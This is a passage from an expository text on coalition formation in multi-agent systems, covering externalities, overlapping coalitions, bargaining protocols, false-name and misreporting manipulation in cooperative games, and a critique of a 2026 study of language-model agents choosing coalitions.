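| Pair | Other two agents apart | Other two agents together |
|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 3 | 2 |
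| {1,3} | 4 | 3 |
| {1,4} | 1 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 5 | 4 |
| {2,4} | 6 | 4 |
| {3,4} | 4 | 3 |

The first search covers 12 of the 15 structures and finds a best total of 8, where {2,3,4} earns 8 and agent 1 earns nothing alone. The other three structures each split the agents into two pairs. The middle column shows that {1,2} and {3,4} can total at most 7, and {1,4} and {2,3} at most 6. Only {1,3} and {2,4}, with a limit of 10, could beat 8. Their actual total is 3 + 4 = 7, so 8 is the optimum.

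The full algorithm, IP+/−, adapts the IP algorithm to externalities:

1. It computes the highest and lowest possible value of every coalition.
2. It discards subspaces that cannot contain a better structure than the others.
3. It examines the structures needed for the first guarantee.
4. It uses an integer programme to choose which subspaces to search next, so that the guarantee rises from 1/⌈n/2⌉ towards 1/2 at the lowest cost.
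5. It searches each subspace as IP does, but uses the coalitions' highest possible values in the bounds.

Step 2 has to allow for the effect on outsiders. In the four-agent game, agents 1 and 4 earn at most 1 together and at least 1.5 apart. When externalities are negative, separating them can't lower the other coalitions' values, so the search can ignore every structure that contains {1,4}. If externalities were positive, separating them might lower those values, so the search couldn't rule out these structures this way. The algorithm applies this kind of test to whole lists of coalition sizes.

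Rahwan and colleagues used games without externalities to compare how many structures each method must search, because the earlier search orders with such guarantees were designed for those games. With 24 agents and a guarantee of one third, the version for negative externalities must search 0.0007% as many structures as Sandholm and colleagues' order and 0.5% as many as Dang and Jennings's. The version for positive externalities must search 0.001% and 1% as many, respectively.

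On random games with 10 to 20 agents, the algorithm's running time grew roughly as 2.32^n for Normal and Uniform values and as 2.7^n for NDCS values. On Normal and Uniform values, it found a coalition structure worth over 90% of the optimum within the first 1% of its running time. With 20 agents, it explored less than a ten-millionth of the search space.

However, these games were unusually regular. A full list of values would not have fitted in memory, so the externalities were generated by a formula that requires storing at most n numbers per coalition. Games based on rivalries between real firms may be harder to search and may include both positive and negative externalities. In their survey, Rahwan and colleagues mention an extension to games in which a merger helps coalitions whose agents are of different types from the merged ones and hurts the rest.

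### Stability depends on what outsiders do next

Suppose drug companies 1 and 2 have merged and split their 18 equally, while company 3 earns 10. By leaving, company 1 would earn 11.1 if the other two stayed apart, but still 9 if they merged. Company 2 would earn 9.9 in the first case and 8 in the second. No other coalition could gain in either case. The division (9, 9, 10) is therefore in the core if departing companies expect the others to merge, but not if they expect them to stay apart.

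The lecture notes *Outside of the traditional games* describe a cautious approach, which gives each coalition the value it would get if outsiders acted to hurt it as much as possible. With negative externalities, this means assuming that the outsiders all merge. The assumption makes more divisions stable, but it can rely on a threat that the outsiders would not carry out. For example, once company 1 has left, companies 2 and 3 have no reason to merge, because they would earn 13 together and 24.9 apart.

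The rule that only the best structure can be stable also fails under the cautious approach. The division (9, 9, 10) is stable even though it totals 28 and the three companies would earn 36 if they all worked alone. The rule's proof uses the total that the coalitions in the better structure could earn by leaving. Here each company expects the worst, so these amounts are 9, 8 and 10, which total only 27. Companies 1 and 2 would both gain by agreeing to separate if company 3 stayed alone, but neither will risk leaving first.

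Expectations about how outsiders will react can also determine whether the best structure is stable. In the four-agent game above, {1} and {2,3,4} together earn 8, and the payoffs (0, 2, 3, 3) are stable if outsiders always merge. If outsiders always split up, {1,3} could earn 4 by leaving and {2,4} could earn 6. The two pairs would therefore need at least 10 in total to stay, so no division of the 8 is stable.

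### Rival versions of the Shapley value

The Shapley value averages what each agent adds on arrival, but with externalities the amount added depends on how the agents yet to arrive are grouped. If company 1 arrives first, it adds 11.1 when the other two companies are separate and 9 when they are together.

Suppose the three companies merge and divide their 12. If we treat companies yet to arrive as working alone, the averages are 4.22, 4.12 and 3.67. If we treat them as a single coalition, the averages are 4.67, 4.67 and 2.67. Only company 3 gets less under the second assumption, because it loses most when the other two merge. Geoffroy de Clippel and Roberto Serrano base their version on the first assumption. Other authors average over several groupings but disagree about which to include.

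Shapley's four axioms don't determine which calculation to use, because both share out exactly 12, treat interchangeable agents equally, are additive, and give nothing to an agent whose moves never change any coalition's value. Another difficulty is deciding what to pay an agent that adds nothing to the coalition it joins but changes the values of other coalitions by joining.

### Agents in several coalitions

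Shehory and Kraus studied overlapping coalitions among cooperative agents in the 1990s. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions*, by Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, introduced the standard model for self-interested agents. Each agent has one unit of a resource, such as time or money, and can divide it among several coalitions. A partial coalition is a list of fractions (r₁, …, rₙ), where rᵢ is the share of its resource that agent i contributes, and the function v gives each list a value. An agent's fractions can't add up to more than 1 across its coalitions, and only agents that contribute to a coalition can share its value.

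Letting coalitions overlap can raise the total value. Suppose three carriers have two lorries each, and every job needs three lorries and pays 1. If each carrier may join only one coalition, they can complete only one job, because each job needs at least two carriers and there are only three. If carrier 2 sends one lorry to carrier 1 and the other to carrier 3, they complete two jobs and earn 2.

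However, overlap increases the number of possible coalitions. If agents can contribute arbitrary fractions of their resources, the number is infinite. Even if each of 20 agents has only three indivisible units, there are 4^20 − 1 possible coalitions, or about 1.1 trillion, compared with about a million without overlap.

### What a departing agent may keep

In the standard model, an agent that leaves its coalition gets nothing more from it. With overlapping coalitions, an agent can leave one project and stay in another, so its partners must decide whether to go on paying it. Chalkiadakis and colleagues define three versions of the core, based on three reactions:

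- **Conservative:** the agent loses its payoff from every project it shares with agents who didn't leave with it.
- **Refined:** it keeps its payoff from projects in which its contribution hasn't changed.
- **Optimistic:** it can also reduce its contribution to a project and keep whatever is left after the others have received their original payoffs.

In their example, firm 1 has 4 units of a resource and firm 2 has 6. A large task needs 5 units and pays 15, while a small task needs 4 and pays 10. The firms work on two large tasks together and earn 30. In each of the following arrangements, both firms get 15 in total:

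| Units from firms 1 and 2 | Payoffs to firms 1 and 2 | Conservative | Refined | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 4, then 3 + 2 | 7 and 8, then 8 and 7 | Stable | Unstable | Unstable |
| 2 + 3 in both tasks | 3 and 12, then 12 and 3 | Stable | Stable | Unstable |
| 2 + 3 in both tasks | 7 and 8, then 8 and 7 | Stable | Stable | Stable |

In the first arrangement, firm 2 can move its 4 units from the first task to a small task of its own and earn 10. Under the refined reaction, it also keeps its 7 from the second task, so it gets 17 and gains from the move. Under the conservative reaction, it loses the 7 and is worse off.

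In the second arrangement, withdrawing from one task frees at most 3 units, which aren't enough for any task. But under the optimistic reaction, firm 2 can take one unit out of the first task. The remaining 4 units can still complete a small task for 10, of which firm 1 keeps its 3 and firm 2 gets 7. Firm 2 then combines the freed unit with its 3 units from the second task to earn another 10, for a total of 17 again. In the third arrangement, firm 1 must keep 7 from the first task, so the same move gives firm 2 only 13.

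In the standard core, only each agent's total payoff matters. Here the totals are the same in all three arrangements, but stability depends on which project each payment comes from and how much each firm has committed to that project.

A later paper with the same main title, *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Zick, Chalkiadakis and colleagues), discusses a fourth reaction, called sensitive, in which any partner affected by an agent's withdrawal also stops paying that agent in the other projects they share. Suppose agent 3 has one project with agent 1, one with agent 2 and one with both, and cuts its contribution to the project with agent 1. It keeps its payoff from the project with agent 2 but loses its payoff from the project with both. Under the refined reaction, it would keep both payoffs.

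### How hard overlap makes the tasks

Finding the best structure can be NP-hard even with one agent, because dividing a large resource among many possible tasks is a version of the knapsack problem. If each agent has only a few units of the resource, dynamic programming can find the best division for a small group. For large groups, the problem remains hard even if coalitions have at most two members and no agent has more than three units. If coalitions can't overlap, limiting them to two members makes the problem easy, because it only requires finding the best matching.

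Zick and colleagues prove this using the exact cover problem, which asks whether some of the given three-item sets together contain every item exactly once. Each item becomes an agent with one unit, and each set becomes an agent with three. A set agent can earn 5 by using all its units alone, or 2 for each item agent from its set that it works with. Working with all three earns 6, but working with only one or two earns less than 5. With t sets and 3q items, the agents can therefore earn a total of 5t + q exactly when q sets cover all the items without overlapping.

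The problem can be solved efficiently if the agents have few units, work only in pairs, and are linked in a tree. An algorithm can then work from the leaves of the tree towards a chosen root, finding the best way for each agent to divide its units among working alone, with the agents below it and with the agent above it. For the three carriers in a line, it would find that carrier 2 should give one lorry to each neighbour. The method extends to networks of low treewidth. All three restrictions matter. For example, if coalitions can be large, the problem is NP-hard even on a star-shaped network in which the central agent has two units and every other agent has one.

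The reaction to departures also affects how hard it is to find a stable division. Zick and colleagues report that when tasks need a certain total contribution, as in the two firms' example, a stable division can be found in polynomial time under the conservative reaction if the agents' resources are small whole numbers. Finding one under the refined reaction is NP-hard. Linear bottleneck games always have a stable outcome, even under the optimistic reaction. In these games, each task needs a fixed set of agents and pays in proportion to the smallest contribution among them, as when several firms own successive sections of a pipeline.

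## When agents bargain, misreport or pose as several

The search methods assume that the agents know every coalition's value and accept whichever structure is best for the group. Independent carriers would choose their own partners, and each would know things about its own costs and lorries that the others could not check. Bargaining then determines which coalitions form, and an agent may gain by lying about itself.

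### A bargaining protocol

Shehory and Kraus (1999), in *Feasible Formation of Coalitions Among Autonomous Agents in Nonsuperadditive Environments*, presented a fast algorithm for games in which merging doesn't always pay. It aims for payoffs in or near the kernel, where no agent has a claim on a partner's payoff. In their simulations the agents' benefits rose within a reasonable time, and more so when more coalitions formed. KCA, which Matthias Klusch and Onn Shehory published in 1996, is a protocol of the same kind. Blankenburg and Klusch (2004), in *On Safe Kernel Stable Coalition Forming among Agents*, describe its steps:

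1. Every agent starts alone, as the leader of its own coalition. The agents tell one another what they would contribute to each possible coalition.
2. Each leader considers merging with each other coalition and computes a kernel division for the structure that would result. If this improves on the current payoffs, the leader proposes the merger and the division together.
3. Each leader accepts the best proposal it has received and tells the other leaders.
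4. One merger takes place. Mergers that both sides have proposed and accepted have priority, then those with the highest total payoff. Any remaining tie goes to the agent with the most computing power.
5. The new coalition chooses a leader, and the agents return to step 2. They stop when nobody accepts a proposal, the grand coalition has formed or time runs out.

In the four-agent game, agents 3 and 4 would get 30 and 50 by merging, each 5 more than they earn alone. Agent 1 would get 30 by merging with either of them, no more than it earns alone. Agents 3 and 4 therefore merge. No further merger is worthwhile, so the protocol stops with the optimal total of 150, divided in the only stable way.

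It is less reliable in the changed game, where {1,4} is worth 84. Agents 1, 3 and 4 would now get 32, 28 and 52 respectively from joining either of the other two. If agents 1 and 4 happen to accept each other's proposals, their merger has priority and the total is 149. Reaching 150 would require agent 4 to leave agent 1 for agent 3, but KCA never splits a coalition.

KCA can also stop too early because it merges only two coalitions at a time. If three agents earn 9 together and nothing in any smaller coalition, no pair has a reason to merge, so all three stay alone and earn nothing.

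There are at most n − 1 mergers among n agents, but each proposal requires a kernel division, which can take about four billion steps for 20 agents. An agent that leads a coalition throughout may have to compute 19 + 18 + … + 1 = 190 of these divisions, which takes about 13 minutes at a billion steps a second. If the agents consider only coalitions of up to three members, the 190 divisions take about a second.

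### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

Two ratios measure how much a group can lose when its members choose their own coalitions. The price of anarchy is the best possible total divided by the total of the worst stable structure, so it measures how badly free choice can turn out. The price of stability uses the best stable structure instead, which gives the loss that remains even if someone steers the agents to the best structure they would keep.

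Suppose that coalitions share their value equally and a structure is stable if no single agent gains by moving. Four agents earn 1 each alone, {1,2} and {3,4} earn 10 each, {1,3} and {2,4} earn 6 each, and every other coalition earns nothing. The only stable structures are {1,2} with {3,4}, which earns 20 in total, and {1,3} with {2,4}, which earns 12. The price of anarchy is 20/12, or about 1.67, and the price of stability is 1.

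Both prices depend on the definition of stability. If two agents could move together, the worse structure would not be stable, because agents 1 and 2 would leave their partners, and the price of anarchy would fall to 1. Under the core, both prices are 1 whenever a stable division exists, because only the best structure can be stable. In the example where three agents earn 9 together and nothing otherwise, no agent gains by moving on its own when all three are alone. That structure is therefore stable against moves by single agents, and the price of anarchy is infinite.

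Sometimes no structure is stable. In the original four-agent game with equal shares, agent 4 gets 45 alone and at most 40 in any coalition, so it always prefers to be alone. But whenever it is alone, agent 1 wants to join it and get 40. If coalitions may refuse newcomers, the only stable structure is {1,3}, {2}, {4}, which has a total value of 145. Both prices are then 150/145, or about 1.03.

### Misreporting values and costs

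An agent might misreport a value it was assigned to calculate, but it can also lie about its own contribution to a coalition. Blankenburg and Klusch give an example with three agents in which {1,2} earns 5, {2,3} earns 2, {1,3} earns 1 and every other coalition earns nothing. Under KCA, agents 1 and 2 form a coalition and get 2 and 3 respectively. If agent 1 exaggerates its contribution to {1,3} so that this pair appears to be worth 4, it appears to have a better alternative to working with agent 2. Agents 1 and 2 still form a coalition, so the lie about {1,3} is never exposed, but agent 1 now gets 3.5 and agent 2 gets 1.5.

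A bigger lie can backfire. If {1,3} appears to be worth 6, it does form, and agent 1 is due 4.5. But the pair earns only 1, so agent 1 must supply the missing 5 and ends up with 4.5 − 5 = −0.5.

To find a safe lie, agent 1 must wait until the others have reported, then simulate the whole negotiation with different false values for up to 2^n coalitions. Blankenburg and Klusch conclude that such fraud is possible but impractical. Their conclusion is convincing for large groups with no limit on coalition size, but not for three agents, or when a size limit makes the simulation fast. Requiring all agents to submit sealed reports before any are opened would be a more reliable safeguard.

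Private costs cause a different problem, because an agent can gain by overstating its own. Suppose a task pays 1 and has two parts, each of which only one agent can do. The agents report their costs, and if these total at most 1, they do the task and each receives its reported cost plus half of the remainder. With true costs of 0.3 and 0.5, honest agents gain 0.1 each. If the first agent reports 0.4 instead, it receives 0.45 and gains 0.15.

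But the second agent has the same incentive. Suppose each agent knows only that the other's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If each expects the other to report two thirds of its true cost plus 0.25, its best response is to do the same. The agents in the example then report 0.45 and 0.58, which add up to more than 1, so they abandon a task that would have earned them 0.2. In general, they do the task only if their true costs total at most 0.75. They abandon 44% of worthwhile tasks, but these are the least profitable, so they lose only 16% of the possible surplus.

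Changing the rule can't remove the loss entirely. Manisterski, David and colleagues (2006), in *Forming Efficient Agent Groups for Completing Complex Tasks*, proved that no protocol can meet all of these conditions when costs are private:

- the agents always carry out the most valuable set of tasks;
- no agent expects to lose by taking part;
- the payments to the agents add up to exactly what the task pays.

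The proof treats the two-part task as a sale. The first agent is a seller whose cost is the lowest price it would accept, and the second is a buyer who would pay up to 1 minus its own cost. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite had already proved that, under the corresponding conditions, no protocol can guarantee that every worthwhile sale takes place.

### Hiding an ability

A controller can sometimes verify agents' costs, for example from receipts. If there is only one task, the controller can then repay those costs and share the surplus equally, which gives agents no reason to hide what they can do. The controller chooses the cheapest team, so hiding an ability can't get an agent chosen, and it may reduce the surplus that the agent shares.

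When there are two tasks, an agent may hide an ability so that it isn't assigned to the less profitable one. In Manisterski and colleagues' example, one task pays 100 and the other pays 8, and each has two parts. Agents 1, 2 and 3 can each do either part of the first task at a cost of 1. The second task needs both agent 3, at a cost of 2, and agent 4, at a cost of 3. The best plan assigns agents 1 and 2 to the first task and agents 3 and 4 to the second, for a total surplus of 98 + 3 = 101.

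Under this plan, agent 3 gets less than 8. If it hides its ability to do the second task, it looks the same as agents 1 and 2. A rule that treats identical agents alike must then give it an average of 98/3, or about 32.7. Agent 3 therefore hides the ability, the second task is not done, and the total surplus falls to 98. Manisterski and colleagues conclude that no protocol works for every set of tasks, even with verified costs. The argument assumes equal treatment and a ban on moving money between tasks. Without the ban, part of the 100 could be used to pay agent 3 to take the second task.

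### One agent with several names

On the internet, an agent can also pretend to be several agents. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues) studies this in games where a coalition's value depends on its members' skills. Suppose a job pays 1 and needs a driver, a trailer and a crane. Agent 1 is the driver, and agent 2 owns the trailer and the crane. The Shapley value gives each of them 1/2. If agent 2 registers the trailer and the crane under separate names, there appear to be three equally necessary agents. Each name then receives 1/3, so agent 2 gets 2/3.

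The same example proves that no rule can prevent agents from gaining by using false names if it pays out the whole value and treats interchangeable agents equally. In the example, such a rule must give each name 1/2 when there are two names and 1/3 when there are three, so an agent can gain by adding a false name.

Several agents can also gain by posing as one. Suppose a job needs a driver and either of two vans with different owners. The Shapley value gives the driver 2/3 of the payoff and each van owner 1/6. If the two owners register as a single firm, the driver can't do the job without that firm, so it gets 1/2 instead of the owners' combined 1/3.

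One defence is to apply the Shapley value to skills instead of agents and pay each agent the total for its skills. Payoffs then don't depend on how many names the agents use. However, an agent that owns both vans gets 1/3 by declaring both and 1/2 by hiding one, because the van it declares becomes indispensable.

Yokoo and colleagues therefore proposed the anonymity-proof core. For every set of skills that agents might declare, it specifies a division among those skills that is in the core, with the divisions set so that no agent gains by hiding a skill. In the van example, it gives everything to the driver. It can be empty even when every set of skills has a non-empty core, although a version that tolerates small shortfalls always exists. The anonymity-proof core is also slow to compute, because the linear programme has about n · 2^n unknowns for n skills.

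Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, found a simpler rule. Let T be the set of all possible skills, and let φ(s) be the Shapley value of skill s when all of them are present. If the agents declare a set of skills S, skill s gets

v(S) × φ(s) / Σ φ(t), with the sum taken over all skills t in S.

In the van example, the agent that declares both vans gets 1/3. If it hides one, it gets (1/6)/(2/3 + 1/6) = 1/5. In general, declaring another skill never reduces an agent's fraction of the total, and it never reduces the total if extra skills do no harm.

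This rule lacks an attractive property of the Shapley value, because it may pay a skill that adds nothing to the skills present. Ohta and colleagues proved that some such loss is unavoidable. Suppose skills a and b together earn 1, as do c and d or any three skills, and no other pair or single skill earns anything. If only a, b and d are present, d adds nothing, so paying it nothing would leave the full 1 to a and b. An agent with a, b and c could then hide c and get 1, so it must get at least 1 when it declares all three. The same argument applies to every set of three skills. Adding up the four sets counts each skill three times, so the four skills would need at least 4/3 in total, but they earn only 1.

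The defences also assume that agents can't claim skills they lack, that each skill is unique, and that whoever sets the payments knows every skill that might appear. Finding a profitable set of false names under the ordinary Shapley value is NP-complete, which offers some protection in large games, but an agent with only two or three skills can try every way of splitting them among false names.

### Splitting votes

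A party can split before an election and divide its seats between two new parties. Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues (2014), in *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games*, give examples with three parties of weight 2, each with a Shapley value of 1/3. If one party splits into two parties of weight 1, the effect depends on the quota:

| Quota | Combined Shapley value after the split | Effect |
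|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/2 | Gain |
| 5 | 1/6 | Loss |
| 4 | 1/3 | None |

With a quota of 6, all parties must agree, so each of the four names gets 1/4. With a quota of 5, each half of the split party makes a difference only when it arrives third and the other half arrives last, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders.

In a game with n players, splitting in two can multiply a player's Shapley value by at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always less than 2. It can also divide the value by as much as (n + 1)/2, so a player may lose much more from a bad split than it would gain from a good one.

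Splitting into more parts can have a larger effect. If three members must all agree and one of them splits into 98 members, those 98 together get 98% of the payment. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) shows that when small players have one vote each and large players can split only into whole votes, the large players' combined Shapley value can't exceed twice their share of the votes, however they split. No such limit exists for the Banzhaf index.

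Deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard. Rey and Rothe (2013), in *False-Name Manipulation in Weighted Voting Games is Hard for Probabilistic Polynomial Time*, proved the stronger result that, for the Shapley value, the problem is among the hardest in PP, a class of questions about whether more than half of a huge set of possibilities have some easily checked property. But this hardness depends on very large weights. A party with 40 seats can split in two in only 20 ways, all of which a computer can check quickly.

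Paying each player in proportion to its weight would make splitting pointless, but it would also give a payoff to a party whose seats never affect the result.

### Trust and privacy

An agent may also fail to do its part. In *DCF-S*, Gerber and Klusch propose a scheme for groups whose members and tasks keep changing. Each coalition's leader stores ratings of other agents' reliability and trustworthiness from past work, and can ask special agents for ratings by others. The leader uses these ratings to simulate alternative coalitions and look for one that acceptably balances profit against the risk of failure. Blankenburg (2013), in *Coalition Formation among Rational Agents in Uncertain and Untrustworthy Environments*, combines trust ratings with cryptography and designs a payment protocol in which an agent is worse off if it pays late or not at all.

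Bargaining usually requires agents to reveal a lot about their business, but in KCA they can hide what they earn alone. Blankenburg and Klusch proved that if an agent subtracts the same amount from the reported value of every coalition it belongs to, its kernel payoff falls by that amount and nobody else's changes. In the four-agent game, agent 4 could subtract 45 and report that it earns nothing alone and that it and agent 3 earn 35 together. It would get 5 of the 35 and keep the hidden 45, for the same total of 50. This doesn't protect agent 4's privacy if agent 3 can work out what the pair really earns. Blankenburg's thesis also includes a coalition formation algorithm designed to preserve privacy.

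### Language models that choose their partners

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, from April 2026, studies language models that choose their own coalitions. It uses a hedonic game, in which each agent ranks the coalitions it could belong to and cares only about who is in its own. The agents don't bargain over payoffs. The value of coalition C is

v(C) = the average, over all skills, of the best member's score − 0.15 × |C|^1.3,

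where |C| is the number of members and the last term is the cost of coordination. Each member's payoff is v(C)/|C|. A structure is Nash-stable if no agent would rather be alone or in another existing coalition, whether or not that coalition wants it.

Such a structure does not always exist. Suppose there is one skill, and agent H scores 1 while agent L scores 0.4. H gets 0.85 alone and L gets 0.25, but each gets about 0.32 if they form a coalition. L would therefore join H when they are apart, and H would leave when they are together.

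The paper proves that a stable structure exists, and that the agents reach one by moving one at a time, under these conditions:

- any two coalitions give an agent either the same payoff or payoffs that differ by at least δ;
- every move that benefits the mover also raises the total value of all coalitions;
- replacing a member with one that is at least as good at every skill never lowers a coalition's value (needed for the existence result);
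- agents recognise the better of two coalitions whenever the payoffs differ by more than ε, where ε is less than δ/2;
- agents give the same answer whenever they face the same choice (needed for convergence).

The argument is that the moves must end because each one raises the total and there are finitely many structures. But the paper acknowledges that the fourth condition fails, since it estimates δ at 0.08 and ε at 0.14 to 0.22. The published scores imply an even smaller δ, since agent 1 would get 0.182 with agent 2 and 0.185 with agent 3.

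A second theorem gives a minimum probability of stability for agents that sometimes change their answers. This minimum is the probability that they answer every comparison consistently times the probability that consistent agents reach a stable structure. If they answer each of five difficult comparisons consistently 86% of the time and each of ten easy ones 98% of the time, the result is 0.86^5 × 0.98^10 × 0.90, or about 35%. The 0.90 is the second probability and comes from the experiments. With the theorem's own lower limit for that probability, about 0.38, the result would be about 15%.

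The experiments used six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, which are all models from 2024. In each round, every agent compared staying with moving, and one agent moved. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The paper's own prompt, called CoalT, told agents to list the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate performance, estimate coordination costs and then state a preference. There were 400 episodes for each method:

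| Method | Episodes classed as stable | Consistency of repeated answers | Accuracy on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random coalitions | 28.3% | – | 58% |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 64% | 72% |
| Join the coalition with the highest payoff | 52.1% | 71% | 69% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% | 75% |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 79% | 77% |
| CoalT | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

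With CoalT, the share of episodes classed as stable fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

The agents' choices do not match the preferences assumed in the theory. With the published scores and formula, each agent gets between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in a pair and less than 0.05 in a trio. Every agent should therefore prefer to be alone by a margin well above ε, so the only stable structure is six single agents. But the six agents formed 2.8 coalitions on average. With that average, at most 36% of episodes could have ended with everyone alone, even if all the rest had ended in a single coalition of six. That is half the share of episodes classed as stable.

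In one episode that the paper presents as a success, agent 1 gave up a payoff of 0.57 to join agents 2 and 3, where its payoff under the formula is 0.04. Agent 1 said it joined them because their skills complemented its own.

The coalitions could be reported as stable because the test asked the agents themselves whether they wanted to move, so an agent that consistently preferred the wrong coalition would pass. The formula may also describe the agents' goals poorly, because the prompt let them judge the coordination costs and working in groups may have helped them answer the questions. The experiments are good evidence that structured prompts make the models' stated preferences more consistent, but they don't show that the models form coalitions that are stable under the theory's payoffs.
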